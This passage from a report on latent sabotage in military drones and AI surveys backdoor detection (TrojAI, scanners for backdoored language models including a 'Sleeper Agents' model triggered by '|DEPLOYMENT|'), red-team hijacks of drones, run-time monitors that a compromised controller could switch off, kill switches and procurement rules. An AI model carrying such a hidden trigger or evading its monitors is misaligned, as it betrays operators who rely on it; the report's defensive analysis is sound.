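| Recognise malicious network traffic (2024) | 0.72 | 0.71 |
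| Generate text (2024) | not listed | 1.00 |

Small differences in the table mean little because the teams did not always use the same test models. The last column also includes related methods that do not reconstruct the trigger. For the lava task, for example, one team measured how strongly each part of the scene pushed the model towards or away from an action. The sight of lava strongly pushed a clean model away from walking into it, but this push was missing in an altered model. The inspectors could therefore see that something was wrong without identifying the trigger.

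For language models, the Purdue team searched for the hidden answer instead of the trigger. Its program tries every possible first word and checks whether the model continues with unusual certainty, as if reciting memorized text. This method achieved a perfect AUC of 1.00 in the contest. But all the altered models in that round had learned to produce a fixed piece of text, and many faults that would interest a saboteur don't involve fixed text.

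A detector with a perfect score can also do much worse on other models. NIST had left some altered language models out of the contest because their triggers did not work reliably enough. When testers later tried 12 of these models on the four detectors that had scored perfectly in the contest, the results varied widely, and the worst detector did about as well as random guessing. In an earlier round with question-answering models, a similar change had made little difference, typically less than 0.05.

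Even a correct reconstruction of a trigger may be too unclear for soldiers to know what painted mark to watch for. In a separate competition, a TrojAI team reconstructed triggers from an image model, and other people tried to identify each one from a list of eight options. From the team's pictures, 92% identified a clownfish and 85% a fork, but only 3% identified an apple.

Inspectors also find patches that exploit accidental weaknesses. The Purdue team tried to identify these by checking whether a patch merely copied the normal differences between two classes. For example, a patch that makes a truck look like a tank by adding something like a gun barrel probably exploits an accidental weakness. This check improved the accuracy of one existing scanner by 17 to 41%, although false alarms remained a problem throughout the programme.

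### Detectors that work only at home

The TrojAI results suggest that a defence ministry is unlikely to find one detector it can use on everything. Reese and colleagues tested detectors submitted for three rounds of image models on models from the other rounds. One detector from the University of California, San Diego, did well on its own round and poorly on the other two. Detectors from the research institute SRI had a similar problem in the last of the three. The Purdue group's detectors improved as the group gained experience, and those it submitted to the last round also did well on the first and reasonably on the second.

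All three rounds used the same basic task, labelling images. Moving a method from images to language took the teams a lot of work, and methods that succeeded in one field often failed in the other. Within object detection, another version of weight analysis scored 0.96 in the 2022 round, which used two network designs and one dataset. With the same settings, it scored 0.52 in the 2023 round, which used more varied designs and datasets.

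A weight-analysis detector for infrared tank recognisers needs practice models, both clean and altered, of the same kind of recogniser. Someone would have to train these for the army, perhaps by the hundred, and the altered ones would contain only the kinds of trigger that the army thought of. NIST made later rounds more realistic by giving teams very few practice models, in some cases just one clean and one altered. Most teams adapted their methods, but no detector yet exists that an army could apply to an unfamiliar recogniser and trust without further work. Combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining several from one team, which suggests that an army should not rely on a single supplier of detectors.

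The programme ended before it could study audio models, AI agents or language models with more than 7 billion parameters. Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved security crisis despite the perfect score in their own table, which came from small, simple cases. A drone's recogniser is smaller still, so their warning applies less to today's weapons than to planning software or future robots that take orders in plain language.

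### Newer methods, and a limit

Microsoft has since tested a scanner called Trigger in the Haystack on language models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It found 36 of 41 altered models (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The altered models also had fixed hidden answers. The scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most, but not all, of six models that had learned to write insecure code in varying forms.

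Thirteen clean models are too few to show that the scanner rarely raises false alarms. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would have one chance in 18 of passing all 13. The paper recommends the scanner as one layer of protection and says the scanner cannot certify a large model as clean.

Sometimes a method finds phrases similar to a trigger but not the trigger itself. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a reconstruction of Anthropic's "Sleeper Agents" model, built on a language model with 7 billion parameters. The trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, and it made the model repeat a hateful sentence. The method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" as most suspicious, but none of them set off the fault. Such a result would give an investigator a useful lead, but it would hardly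 prove sabotage.

An owner who trained the model can also examine the training data, an approach that TrojAI mostly left aside. *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment. The method calculates how much each part of a training example contributed to the model's answer, then groups the examples that the model handles in a similar way. Poisoned examples tend to form their own group, because the trigger affects the model's answer more than anything else in them. An expert has to decide whether such a group comes from sabotage or an innocent quirk of the data.

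Høyheim and colleagues tested this method on a model that watches network traffic for intruders. The model had about 10,500 weights, thousands of times fewer than a typical object detector. The trigger appeared in 1% of the examples. The method works only if the data contains the trigger, so it doesn't help when a supplier delivers a finished model and withholds the poisoned pictures.

Even with better methods, no practical test could certify every possible model as free of backdoors. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved two results under standard cryptographic assumptions. The first is that a dishonest trainer can give any classifier a backdoor that no test of its answers can find in a realistic amount of time. The second is that, for a narrow family of training methods based on random features, the trainer can hide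 a backdoor even from an inspector who has the weights and the training data. Nobody has shown that a drone's recogniser contains either kind of backdoor.

### Removing a backdoor

An owner who can't be sure of detecting a backdoor could assume that every model has one and try to clean them all. Reese and colleagues cite work by Goldwasser and colleagues as a reason to take this approach seriously. To clean models, the TrojAI teams tried further training on clean data, cutting out suspicious parts of the network, and making the model forget its task and relearn it.

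NIST scored these repairs by fidelity, the share of the attack's success that the repair eliminates multiplied by the share of normal accuracy that survives. Suppose a trigger works 95% of the time before the repair and 5% afterwards, while accuracy on clean pictures falls from 94% to 90%. Fidelity is then (90/95) × (90/94), or about 0.91. Because the two shares are multiplied, a team cannot score well by disabling the trigger if the repair also ruins the model's normal accuracy.

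On image models, simply cutting out weights scored 0.52. The best method reported for this task, which corrected the model's internal signals as it processed each picture, scored 0.97 in one part of the report and 0.94 in another. The trigger still worked about 7% of the time, so if an enemy showed it to 500 drones, about 35 would misbehave, and possibly more if each drone had several chances to see it. On language models, the best score was only 0.52, roughly the score for a repair that halves the attack's success rate and does no other damage.

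Reese and colleagues therefore describe completely removing a backdoor as an unsolved problem. Repairs can weaken it, but the owner can't be certain that none of it remains. A partial repair could be better than nothing for a large language model, which may have been very expensive to train. But a drone's recogniser is small enough that an army can discard it and train another, as long as the army doesn't reuse the poisoned data.

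## How can a weapon be built so that a hidden fault does less harm?

No inspection is certain to find a hidden fault, so designers also try to limit the damage one bad part can do to a weapon, or one bad weapon to a fleet. Most of their methods come from safety engineering, which deals with accidents, but a saboteur who knows the design can look for the cases it doesn't cover.

### Proved software and isolation

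Programmers can sometimes use formal verification to prove mathematically that a program meets its specification, with a computer checking each step of the proof. Unlike a test, a proof covers every possible input, including the rare ones a saboteur would pick as triggers. A malicious rule hidden in the program would make the proof fail, unless the specification allowed it.

DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) tried this on a hobbyist's quadcopter and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter almost ten metres long that can fly with or without a pilot. Each had a flight computer to keep it in the air and a mission computer to run the radio link and the camera. The attackers, known as the Red Team, came from the research firm Draper and the security company AIS, according to Aviation Today's *DARPA Program Makes Progress with Aircraft Cyber Security Research*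 (2016). *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, by Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, explains that the attackers received all the design documents, source code and finished programs.

The original software did not stop the Red Team from taking over the quadcopter in several ways and breaking into the helicopter within an hour. In 2013 they could have crashed the helicopter or flown it anywhere, according to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo* describes how hackers got into an ordinary quadcopter through its camera, overwrote the encryption keys for its radio link and flew it back to their own base.

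The camera software did not need to access those keys, but nothing prevented it. HACMS blocked that access with seL4, a microkernel of about 10,000 lines of code. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that controls which memory and devices each program may use. The proofs show that, on a correctly configured system, no program can change data or gain powers unless the design allows it. For one family of processors, the proofs also cover the finished machine instructions, so an altered compiler like Thompson's could not change the kernel without breaking the proof.

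Boeing's engineers fitted seL4 to the helicopter in stages. They first ran the old mission software on it unchanged, a step that added no security, and then split that software into separate compartments. Finally, they rewrote the most important parts, such as the handling of commands, in a programming language that rules out many common errors. They left the camera software unchanged in its own compartment.

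The Red Team then had six weeks to break in and failed, according to DARPA's *HACMS*. Next they received full control of the camera's compartment and could not get out of it. In February 2017 the team repeated the test in flight, with test pilots aboard. Two attacks failed on the final version. One came from a tampered maintenance device in a USB socket. The other came from camera software that a supplier had supposedly altered, which tried to reroute the helicopter into closed airspace.

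This is strong evidence about intruders, because few real intruders would have so much help. The defence is also the only one of these that anyone has tested in flight against simulated supply-chain sabotage. But the Red Team had no chance to plant anything in the chips or the trusted parts of the software years beforehand, and the proofs leave several openings for a saboteur who did.

The flight computer ran VxWorks, a commercial operating system that had no such proof. Cofer and colleagues considered this acceptable because the mission computer shielded it from the outside world. That is a good argument against attacks by radio, but a fault planted in VxWorks before delivery could activate on a set date without any outside signal. The proofs also assume that the chips work as described. A chip alteration like A2, which gives an ordinary program the rights of the operating system, could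 break the separation between the compartments. The proofs did not cover jamming or information leaks through timing, and only an informal argument linked the proved parts to the security of the whole aircraft.

The most important gap for an armed drone is that isolating a compartment does not make the data it sends correct. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* acknowledges that an attacker in the camera's compartment could still pass incorrect data to the mission software. The mission software checks that data, which is enough to keep a helicopter on course. But if a drone has been altered to overlook missile launchers, a false "no launcher here" would pass the check because it is a valid message. Proving the recogniser correct would require a mathematical definition of what a launcher looks like, which nobody has.

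The method also takes a lot of work. The team rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* claims that such systems can cost less than traditional testing, but only where security depends mainly on keeping the parts separate.

### From demonstration to service

In June 2025 the US Air Force chose the MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone, as the first weapon for testing tools developed from this work. DARPA's *Accelerating cyber resilience* (2025) puts the project's length at about 24 months, so it should end around mid-2027. One aim is to shorten the 12 to 18 months of testing that a typical software upgrade now needs. DARPA plans further trials with the Army, the Navy and NASA. It is also offering money for smaller 18-month projects, in which a red team attacks a system before and after the changes, according to DARPA's *Resilient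 Software Systems Capstone*.

Another DARPA project has run mission software for a group of surveillance drones inside an isolated compartment on seL4. The seL4 Foundation reports that the software needed no changes, but the drones were simulated. The foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026) lists a demonstration on the Throwbot 3, a small reconnaissance robot that soldiers and police throw into buildings, and early prototypes of software for the US Army's unmanned ground vehicles. An abstract in the same collection from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre describes real deployments but doesn't mention weapons. None of these public examples is an armed drone in regular service, but they may be incomplete, because the foundation says many uses "are not or cannot be public".

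### A simpler controller in reserve

A run-time monitor is a separate, simpler mechanism that watches a system in use and overrides it when it leaves set limits. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes the standard design, called Simplex. A capable but untrusted controller normally runs the machine, and the monitor determines when to switch to a simple backup controller. The backup doesn't have to do the same job, according to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026). A drone's backup controller could ignore the mission and only fly the drone home.

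The monitor has to switch early enough for the reserve controller to succeed. Suppose a drone may not cross a certain line. It flies at speed *v*, the switch takes *t* seconds, and the reserve controller can brake at *a*. The monitor must act at a distance of at least

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/2*a*

from the line. At 30 metres per second, with half a second's delay and braking of 5 m/s², that is 15 + 90 = 105 metres. At 60 metres per second it is 390 metres. A fast drone therefore loses a wide strip of its permitted area to the safety margin.

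A monitor's great advantage is that it stops a drone heading for the line whether the cause is a backdoor, a hijacking or a bug. But it catches only the misbehavior it measures. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that such systems mostly guard against collisions and similar dangers, and proposes additional checks on whether a driverless car can still complete its route and avoid forbidden areas. A drone that flies a perfect route but fails to report launchers would pass even those checks.

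Designers can apply the same idea to the weapon itself by adding a small circuit board with its own processor, satellite receiver and map of the area where the drone may attack. The board controls one of two switches in the firing circuit and closes it only when the drone is inside that area. The main computer controls the other switch, and the warhead can't go off unless both are closed. If the main computer has no connection that lets it change the map, altered software on it can't extend the area.

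The board adds weight and cost, and somebody has to load a new map before each mission. It also can't distinguish a friendly truck from an enemy one inside the permitted area, and false satellite signals could make its receiver report the wrong position. A saboteur might tamper with it through the tool that loads the maps, or through a chip that both computers use. The board can only stop the drone from attacking, so it doesn't help against a fault that shuts the drone down.

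*UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) describes a kind of attack on drones that threatens both the HACMS approach and run-time monitoring when either is used alone, which is a reason to combine them. For example, a monitor that runs on the same computer as the software it watches needs to be isolated from that software, which could otherwise switch it off.

### Three controllers and a vote

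Some aircraft carry several computers and follow the majority. Suppose a drone has three controllers, a saboteur has compromised each with probability *p* = 5%, and these chances are independent. The probability that he controls at least two is

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ = 0.0071 + 0.0001, or about 0.7%.

This is much lower than the 5% risk with a single controller. But if all three controllers share the component he altered, he compromises all three at once and the risk is 5% again.

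Most real designs would fall in between. If the controllers also share one chip that has a 1% chance of being compromised, the total risk is about 1.7%, and the chip accounts for more than half of it. Nuclear plants have had the same problem with digital controls. According to *GURU* (2026), the main concern about many units failing together in these plants is a software fault present in every identical copy, and the established defence is to use different designs. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) adds that such shared faults are common in components that learn from data.

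Recognisers with different designs are hard to obtain. An army could buy three from three companies, but if the companies all started from the same downloaded model, all three recognisers might inherit its backdoor.

Requiring all three controllers to agree before the drone fires would better protect an army's own troops, but it would also make the drone much easier to disarm. The saboteur would need all three controllers to cause a wrongful attack, which has a probability of 0.05³, or one in 8,000. But he could block an attack with any one of them, and the probability that he has at least one is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%.

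Voting needs three computers and the power to run them, which is too much for a cheap FPV drone. The vote counter must also be trustworthy, since a saboteur who controls it doesn't need to tamper with the controllers. But the counter can be very simple, which makes it a good candidate for a proof of correctness.

### Mixed fleets and slower updates

The same logic applies to whole fleets, but splitting a fleet between two types can make it more likely that too few drones will work. The army in the earlier example has 500 identical drones, needs 300, and faces a 1% chance that a shared fault disables them all. If it instead buys 250 each of two unrelated types, each with its own 1% chance of such a fault, the chance of losing every drone falls to one in 10,000. But losing either type would leave at most 250 drones, so the chance of having too few rises from 1% to about 2%.

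With five types of 100 drones each, the army can lose one type and carry on. If it loses two, 300 drones remain, and ordinary failures will almost certainly bring the number below what it needs. The chance of losing two or more types is about 0.1%, a tenth of the risk with a single type.

Five types also mean five sets of spare parts, five training courses and five suppliers to check. If inspectors had too little time for each type, and the chance of a hidden fault rose from 1% to 3% per type as a result, the army's risk would be about 0.85%, so it would have gained very little. The benefit also disappears if the five types run the same purchased software.

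An army can get some of this diversity without buying different drones by staggering its updates. Suppose it installs each new version on 25 of its 500 drones and waits two weeks before updating the rest. This catches bugs that show up quickly. A dormant fault would pass the trial, but if the enemy attacked during those two weeks, only 25 drones would have it. Staggering therefore works best against an intruder who breaks into the update system just before an invasion.

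Updating the fleet in stages does little against a fault planted three years ago, which every drone will have by now. The army could keep half the fleet one version behind at all times, so that a fault in the latest version never reached all the drones before the next release. But that half would also wait longer for security repairs, and an enemy can study a published repair to find the flaw that remains in drones without it.

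### Circuits that disrupt triggers

*Silencing Hardware Backdoors* (Waksman and Sethumadhavan, 2011) proposes leaving a possible trojan in the chip and keeping its trigger from occurring, in one of three ways depending on the type of trigger.

Cutting the power regularly can stop a fault that is triggered by a count of running time. If engineers test a chip for one hour from startup and then restart it at least once an hour in service, a counter that loses its value at each restart can never get further than it did in the test. The drone must be able to keep flying during the restart, for example by saving its data and briefly using a second chip.

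If the trigger is a particular value, a small trusted circuit can scramble the data before the suspect part receives it and unscramble the result. For a part that only stores or moves data, the circuit can combine each 32-bit value with a random number. Even if the saboteur sends the trigger value, the scrambled version has almost no chance of matching it. Scrambling is harder for a part that does calculations, because the circuit must still be able to recover the correct answer. For a part that squares numbers, the circuit could multiply the input by a random *r* and divide the result by *r*².

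The third type of trigger needs a sequence of events. The trusted circuit can reorder events whose order doesn't matter, or insert harmless extra ones.

Waksman and Sethumadhavan measured an average slowdown of less than 1% on a standard set of test programs. The idea is attractive because the owner doesn't have to know whether the chip contains a trojan. But the added circuits must themselves be trustworthy, and some part of the chip must eventually handle unscrambled data. Restarts don't help if the counter is in memory that keeps its contents without power, or if the chip gets the date from a satellite. The method is also meant for digital faults in a chip's design, whereas A2, which appeared five years later, is analogue and added at the factory. A restart would drain A2's capacitor, but the attacker's program could recharge it.

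### Human circuit breakers

On 6 May 2010 the American stock market fell by nearly 10% within minutes, partly because computers were trading with one another at high speed. Regulators then introduced "circuit breakers", which halt trading when prices plunge. In Defense One, Scharre proposes "human circuit breakers" for autonomous weapons, people who can halt a weapon that begins to fail. He points out that the soldiers operating the Patriots in 2003 could disable the systems after the accidents because they were standing next to them.

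The comparison with the stock market is only partly reassuring. An exchange already handles the trades and can halt them automatically, whereas a person watching a fleet has to notice the problem, decide and send an order. If this takes 20 seconds and 50 faulty drones each need 10 seconds to reach a target, the order arrives after all the attacks. Nobody can undo an explosion afterwards, the way an exchange can cancel some trades.

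A person is more useful against slow failures. During a two-hour search, someone might notice that the drones have reported no launchers in an area where scouts can see several, and recall the drones. That person needs information from outside the drones, since the drones' own reports would look normal.

The main weakness of a software kill switch, as Scharre acknowledges, is that it works only if the communication link works and the weapon still responds to commands. An enemy who plans to trigger a hidden fault has good reason to jam the link at the same time.

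### Who can switch the weapon off?

A remote shutdown command can stop a runaway weapon, but anyone who steals the code for it can use it to disable one that is working properly. The proofs in HACMS don't solve this, because Cofer and colleagues assume that an authorised user may give any order, including one that destroys the aircraft. They say that if an attacker takes over that user's identity, "no straightforward mitigation is possible".

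An army can make a stolen shutdown code less useful by giving every drone its own code, provided it doesn't keep all the codes on one server. It can also require codes from two of three officers to shut a drone down. If an enemy has a 5% chance of stealing each officer's code, the chance of stealing at least two is about 0.7%. But if each officer has a 10% chance of being out of reach when a drone has to be stopped, there is about a 3% chance that nobody can stop it.

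Jamming can also block a genuine shutdown order. One answer is to make the drone stop unless its operators keep renewing its permission to operate. If each permission lasts ten minutes, a runaway drone flying at 30 metres per second could travel at most 18 kilometres after the last renewal. But an enemy could then stop the whole fleet by jamming it for ten minutes, without stealing or planting anything. Drones that can work without a radio link would also lose their main advantage.

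Altered software might also ignore the order or the expiry, so the cut-off should be in separate hardware, as the firing limits are. That hardware then becomes one of the most valuable parts for a saboteur to alter.

A 2016 article on the Oxford University Politics Blog objects to the whole aim of making such weapons secure. It argues that a virtually unhackable learning machine would be very dangerous because it might decide for itself which orders to follow. This is wrong about HACMS, whose aircraft do not learn and accept every properly authorised order. But the article is right to worry about updates, because an owner can't repair a weapon that accepts no changes from outside.

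### A safe state in battle

Designers of monitors and shutdown systems must also decide what the machine should do afterwards. A driverless car can usually pull over. For a weapon in battle every choice has a drawback, and an enemy may provoke the response on purpose:

| Response to an alarm or a lost link | When it helps | What an enemy gains by provoking it |
|---|---|---|
| Land or stop at once | The drone is threatening its own side | A drone out of action, and perhaps an intact one to study |
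| Return to base | Test flights and patrols | The mission ends, and a faulty drone flies towards its owners |
| Fly on with the weapon locked | Reconnaissance still has value | No attack takes place |
| Self-destruct | Capture would reveal secrets | The drone's destruction, without firing a shot |
| Carry on as ordered | Jamming is likely and the target is certain | Nothing from jamming alone, but a runaway drone keeps going |

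Suppose an alarm means real danger with probability *q*, that carrying on in that case would do harm *H*, and that stopping would do harm *L*. Stopping is better if *qH* is greater than *L*. For one drone near friendly troops, *H* is large and *L* is the loss from a missed attack, so the drone should stop even if most alarms are false. But if all 500 drones raise an alarm on the morning of an invasion, *L* may be the loss of the front line. A saboteur who wants that result can trigger false alarms in the monitors without damaging any drones.

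Commanders could choose the response before each mission, so that drones flying over friendly troops stop early and those deep in enemy territory keep going longer. They could also let the first 20 drones stop automatically and have a person decide whether to stop the rest. That would keep a false alarm from grounding the fleet, but if the alarm were genuine, 480 faulty drones would keep flying until that person decided.

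## How do governments keep compromised parts and suppliers out of weapons?

Governments set rules on how makers design and test weapons, which countries parts may come from, and which companies may sell to the armed forces. Since no inspection can reliably find a hidden fault, officials mostly enforce these rules by checking things they can see, such as a test report, a factory's address or the wording of a contract.

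### The Pentagon's rules on autonomy

The main American rules are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced the directive of November 2012. Like the earlier version, it lists supply chain infiltration among the causes of failure. It requires cybersecurity and "anti-tamper mechanisms", which make a system harder to alter or show that it has been altered. The required strength of these protections depends on the harm that could result if the weapon attacked the wrong target or "unauthorized parties" interfered with it.

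The 2012 version referred to losing control of a weapon to unauthorized parties. Interference is broader and also covers making drones overlook missile launchers.

A weapon must also complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or request an operator's input. Most new autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. At the second review, the officials must verify that protections against tampering are in place and that someone will monitor changes in the weapon's surroundings, data and use. When engineers later change the software, testers must check that critical safety features still work.

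These rules have gaps that a saboteur could use. They don't apply to unarmed aircraft, so they wouldn't cover a reconnaissance drone that fails to spot launchers, even though gunners may rely on its reports. Semi-autonomous weapons need no senior review, and the deputy secretary can waive the review for any weapon in cases of urgent military need. Under the directive, a drone that attacks nothing has failed. But the directive defines minimising failure as reducing unintended attacks to an acceptable level while meeting the mission's objectives, so the duty to minimise failures is mainly about drones that attack the wrong things.

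Before a weapon enters service, its testers must show that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behavior. This sensible requirement would shorten the time a fault planted in software remains in place. But an intruder who gets into the update system could also use it to corrupt thousands of drones quickly.

It is unclear how closely weapon developers follow such rules. In October 2026 the GAO published a survey of ten officials working on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 military AI projects. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project once it was in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The office that helps teach the Pentagon's guidelines on responsible AI had filled only three of its ten posts. These answers suggest that monitoring after delivery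 gets less attention than the written rules imply. They don't show that anyone broke the directive, because the GAO was measuring the projects against a non-binding 2021 memo and some projects were at an early stage.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and told it to review the text every year. The directive had no fixed revision cycle before then, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. In July, Just Security described the update as pending, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by late November.

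New Pentagon software rules took effect on 8 September. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, developers must treat AI-written code as unverified, and a person must approve any AI-generated change to functions that affect security or safety. Developers must also record which models and important datasets they used. If someone later discovers that a dataset was poisoned, this record should make it much easier to find the programs that depend on it.

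The same rules tell developers to reuse existing software where they can. A component examined by ten teams may well be safer than ten components each examined by one team. But any hidden fault in a shared component will reach more weapons.

### What the UN talks say about hacking

Governments discuss autonomous weapons at the UN under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. In 2019 its members adopted eleven guiding principles. Under one of them, a state developing or acquiring such weapons should consider physical security and other safeguards, including "cyber-security against hacking or data spoofing". The principles aren't binding, and a state could follow this one by considering safeguards without adopting any.

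The convention's review conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. A group of government experts now has two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Before the conference, the experts had agreed on the elements of such an instrument but not on its legal status, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

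About 100 countries wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention governing the talks has 128 member states and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome of the talks a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted a missed opportunity. It wants states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and to restrict the rest.

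Even the treaty the ICRC wants would do little about latent sabotage. A sabotaged weapon is unpredictable, but its owner has years of test results suggesting otherwise and would sincerely declare that it complied. Foreign inspectors could look for faults the owner had missed, but few armies would show their weapons' software to inspectors from countries they might fight. A treaty might still reduce the harm indirectly, for example by requiring that operators be able to stop a weapon after launch.

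### Bans by country of origin

Governments have gone further in restricting where parts come from. The American defence policy law for 2020 forbids the Pentagon to buy or operate Chinese drones, with some exceptions. It also forbids drones with Chinese flight controllers, radios, data transmission devices, cameras, gimbals (motorised mounts that keep cameras steady), ground control systems or operating software. The list is fairly well chosen, because most of these parts run code, handle commands or determine what the operator sees. It leaves out motors and batteries. The American Security Drone Act of 2023 extended restrictions on Chinese drones to other federal agencies.

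On 22 December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) added all foreign-made drones and critical drone components to its "Covered List" of equipment it considers a security risk. The FCC approves radio equipment for sale in the United States, and new models on the list can't get that approval. The listing covers products from allies as well as China, and it includes motors and batteries. Models with earlier approval stayed on the market. In January 2026 the FCC also exempted, until the start of 2027, drones that the Pentagon had vetted and drones with enough American content.

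The FCC's listing mainly affects civilian buyers, such as farmers and police forces. It affects weapons indirectly, by steering civilian money towards manufacturers that could also supply the armed forces. In a July 2025 memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had directed the military to equip its troops with American-built drones, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*.

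India took a narrower approach. In August 2023 Reuters reported that the government had barred makers of its military drones from using Chinese components, because officials feared that cameras, radios and operating software might be used for spying. One manufacturer told Reuters that about 70% of the goods in the supply chain came from China, and that even a Polish supplier would get some of its components there. In early 2025, according to Indian press reports, the defence ministry cancelled contracts for 400 transport drones over Chinese parts. The cancellation suggests that the ministry enforces the rule at least some of the time, but also that it signed the contracts before it knew what was in the drones.

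Banning Chinese parts makes drones more expensive and harder to produce in quantity. The Carnegie Endowment found that many Chinese components have no alternatives yet, which is a serious problem for an army that wants tens of thousands of drones next year. Suppose an army has $100 million and can buy either 50,000 drones with Chinese parts at $2,000 each or 25,000 without them at $4,000 each. If the chance of an enemy disabling the whole fleet in a war is 20% with the parts and 5% without, the army would have on average 40,000 working drones with the parts (50,000 × 0.8) and 23,750 without them (25,000 × 0.95).

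The ban looks better if the army needs at least 20,000 drones to hold its positions. The army would then have a 20% chance of defeat with the cheap fleet and a 5% chance with the expensive one. It could also split the money and buy 20,000 expensive drones and 10,000 cheap ones. If the enemy disabled the cheap ones, the army would still have the 20,000 it needs. Nobody knows the true probabilities, so governments that impose such bans are partly guessing.

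Depending on a hostile country for parts is dangerous even if none of the parts contains a fault. In October 2024 China imposed sanctions on Skydio, an American drone maker that bought its batteries there, and Skydio had to limit customers to one battery per drone. Such supply cuts are a strong reason to have other sources of motors and batteries, even though these parts are poor places to hide a sophisticated trigger.

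### Made at home

A part's country of origin is only a rough guide to whether it has been tampered with. Actel, which built an undocumented access route into its military chip, was an American company, and so is SolarWinds, whose build machine put intruders' code into its updates. A hostile intelligence service may also prefer to corrupt a domestic supplier because inspectors trust it more. A ban on Chinese parts does remove an important advantage the Chinese government has, which is that it can put legal pressure on companies in China. To tamper with parts from a factory in Ohio, it would have to bribe somebody there or break into the factory's computers.

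A country-of-origin rule also works only if the buyer knows where a part comes from. Even the supplier may not know, as Kraken's failed checks on the Royal Navy's K3 Scout boats showed. A camera contains chips, lenses and software from many firms, and a distributor can relabel the box. Officials could trace every component of a fighter jet if they were willing to pay for it, but an army that buys cheap drones by the thousand will probably have to trust the paperwork for most of them.

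### What a friendly supplier can withhold

Foreign suppliers also have power over weapons that contain no enemy parts. In March 2025, after the United States had suspended military aid and intelligence for Ukraine, European politicians and newspapers asked whether the F-35 fighters it had sold to its allies had a "kill switch" that could disable them remotely. A spokesman for the German defence company Hensoldt told the newspaper *Bild* that the kill switch was more than a rumour, but that the United States could more easily ground the aircraft through their mission-planning software.

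The Pentagon's F-35 office replied that there was no kill switch. The Swiss defence ministry and the Belgian chief of defence also denied that the United States could control their aircraft remotely. These denials are probably true, because nobody has publicly produced evidence of such a switch and its discovery would badly damage American arms exports. However, most buyers cannot check because they do not have the source code.

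Foreign owners of the F-35 depend on the United States for spare parts, software updates and mission data files, which help the aircraft recognise enemy radars and other threats. If Washington withheld these, the aircraft could still take off but would become less useful over weeks and months. The owners would know what was happening and could complain, look for substitutes or give way, whereas latent sabotage would give them no such warning.

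In December 2022 The Wall Street Journal, citing American officials, reported that the Pentagon had secretly modified the HIMARS truck-mounted rocket launchers it sent to Ukraine so that they could not fire long-range missiles. This was meant to reduce the risk of Ukraine hitting targets deep inside Russia. In October 2023 Ukraine fired its first American long-range ATACMS missiles. If the report was right, someone must by then have removed the limit from at least some launchers or supplied others without it.

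The reported limit has most elements of latent sabotage. It was deliberate, and the launcher worked normally except when a crew tried to fire a certain missile. It was also hidden if nobody had told the Ukrainians, and a crew might then have discovered it in the middle of a battle, whatever Washington's reasons were. If both governments had agreed on the limit, it would be a condition of the gift.

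### Anthropic and the Department of War

A similar question about a supplier's limits reached the American courts in 2026. The dispute was about limits that Anthropic had openly stated for Claude, its general AI model, which the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) was using. Claude is not a weapon, and nobody has shown that it contained a hidden fault.

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, contains most of the public evidence. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a contract that would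 allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two.

Anthropic said that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, where mistakes could be grave, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI surveillance could do. Hegseth said that no private company should have a veto over military decisions, and that the department could choose from many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. Each position is reasonable on its own, because a manufacturer knows its product's weaknesses better than the customer does, and an elected government has a better claim than a company to decide how a country fights.

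On 27 February 2026 Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk. Hegseth also told defence contractors to stop all business with it. On 3 March he signed formal determinations under two procurement laws.

### Could the company switch Claude off?

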